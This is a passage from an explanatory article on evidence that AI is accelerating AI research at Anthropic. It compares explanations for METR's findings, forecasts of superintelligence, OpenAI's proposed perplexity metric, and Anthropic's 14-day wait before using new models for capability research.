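| Explanation | Who suggests it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps more with each new model | METR, tentatively | Scores rise faster and faster |
| Anthropic adopted reasoning training late | nostalgebraist | Scores keep rising at the new, steady pace |
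| Mythos came from an unusually large training run | Ord, Forecasting AI Futures | The pace falls back, perhaps not all the way |
| Tests favour tasks that are easy to mark | Naam | Scores race ahead while AI handles only slightly longer real tasks |

Other researchers have extrapolated much further from the pattern in METR's report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now considers superintelligence within one or two years much more likely. The blogger thezvi is less sure, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

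Cotra's forecast depends mostly on its "if" condition. Whether acceleration compounds depends on the returns to research, which are still uncertain. If better algorithms help only with more compute, Anthropic's speed-up would fade once its supply of chips stopped growing, however good its AI researchers became.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay could slow the rise in Anthropic's scores in 2027, which may make the next few readings hard to interpret.

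A measure proposed by OpenAI might help separate the explanations. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is the exponential of the average error in predicting the next token. A perplexity of 7 means that predicting the next token is as hard as picking among seven equally likely tokens. The measure describes a model before any reasoning training. If Anthropic merely adopted reasoning training late, its models' perplexity should have kept improving at the old rate, whereas general help from AI should have sped up pretraining research as well. Companies would have to test their models on the same text to compare them fairly.

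### Is this a narrow skill growing by itself?

AI went from olympiad gold in mathematics to famous open problems in little more than a year, which raises the question of whether AI research could follow. Some AI research, such as AlphaEvolve's tasks, is as easy to check and repeat as mathematics. But a new training method may work in a small model and fail in a large one, and finding out can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Claude's share of the work should keep rising well beyond a quarter if most useful research can be done on small models. Otherwise, it may stall once Claude has taken over the parts that are easy to score.

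For now, the growth depends on people, who decide what to investigate, judge unclear results and approve the large training runs. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor, though it may soon be able to. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Over the summer, Anthropic finished training a new model every month or two, so 14 days is a noticeable part of the cycle. The wait may slow research only a little, though, since staff can go on using the previous model. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify that it follows the rule.

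The skill is not narrow either, because the models that help Anthropic's researchers are general language models. Even AlphaEvolve, whose individual tasks are very narrow, uses a general language model to generate its proposals.
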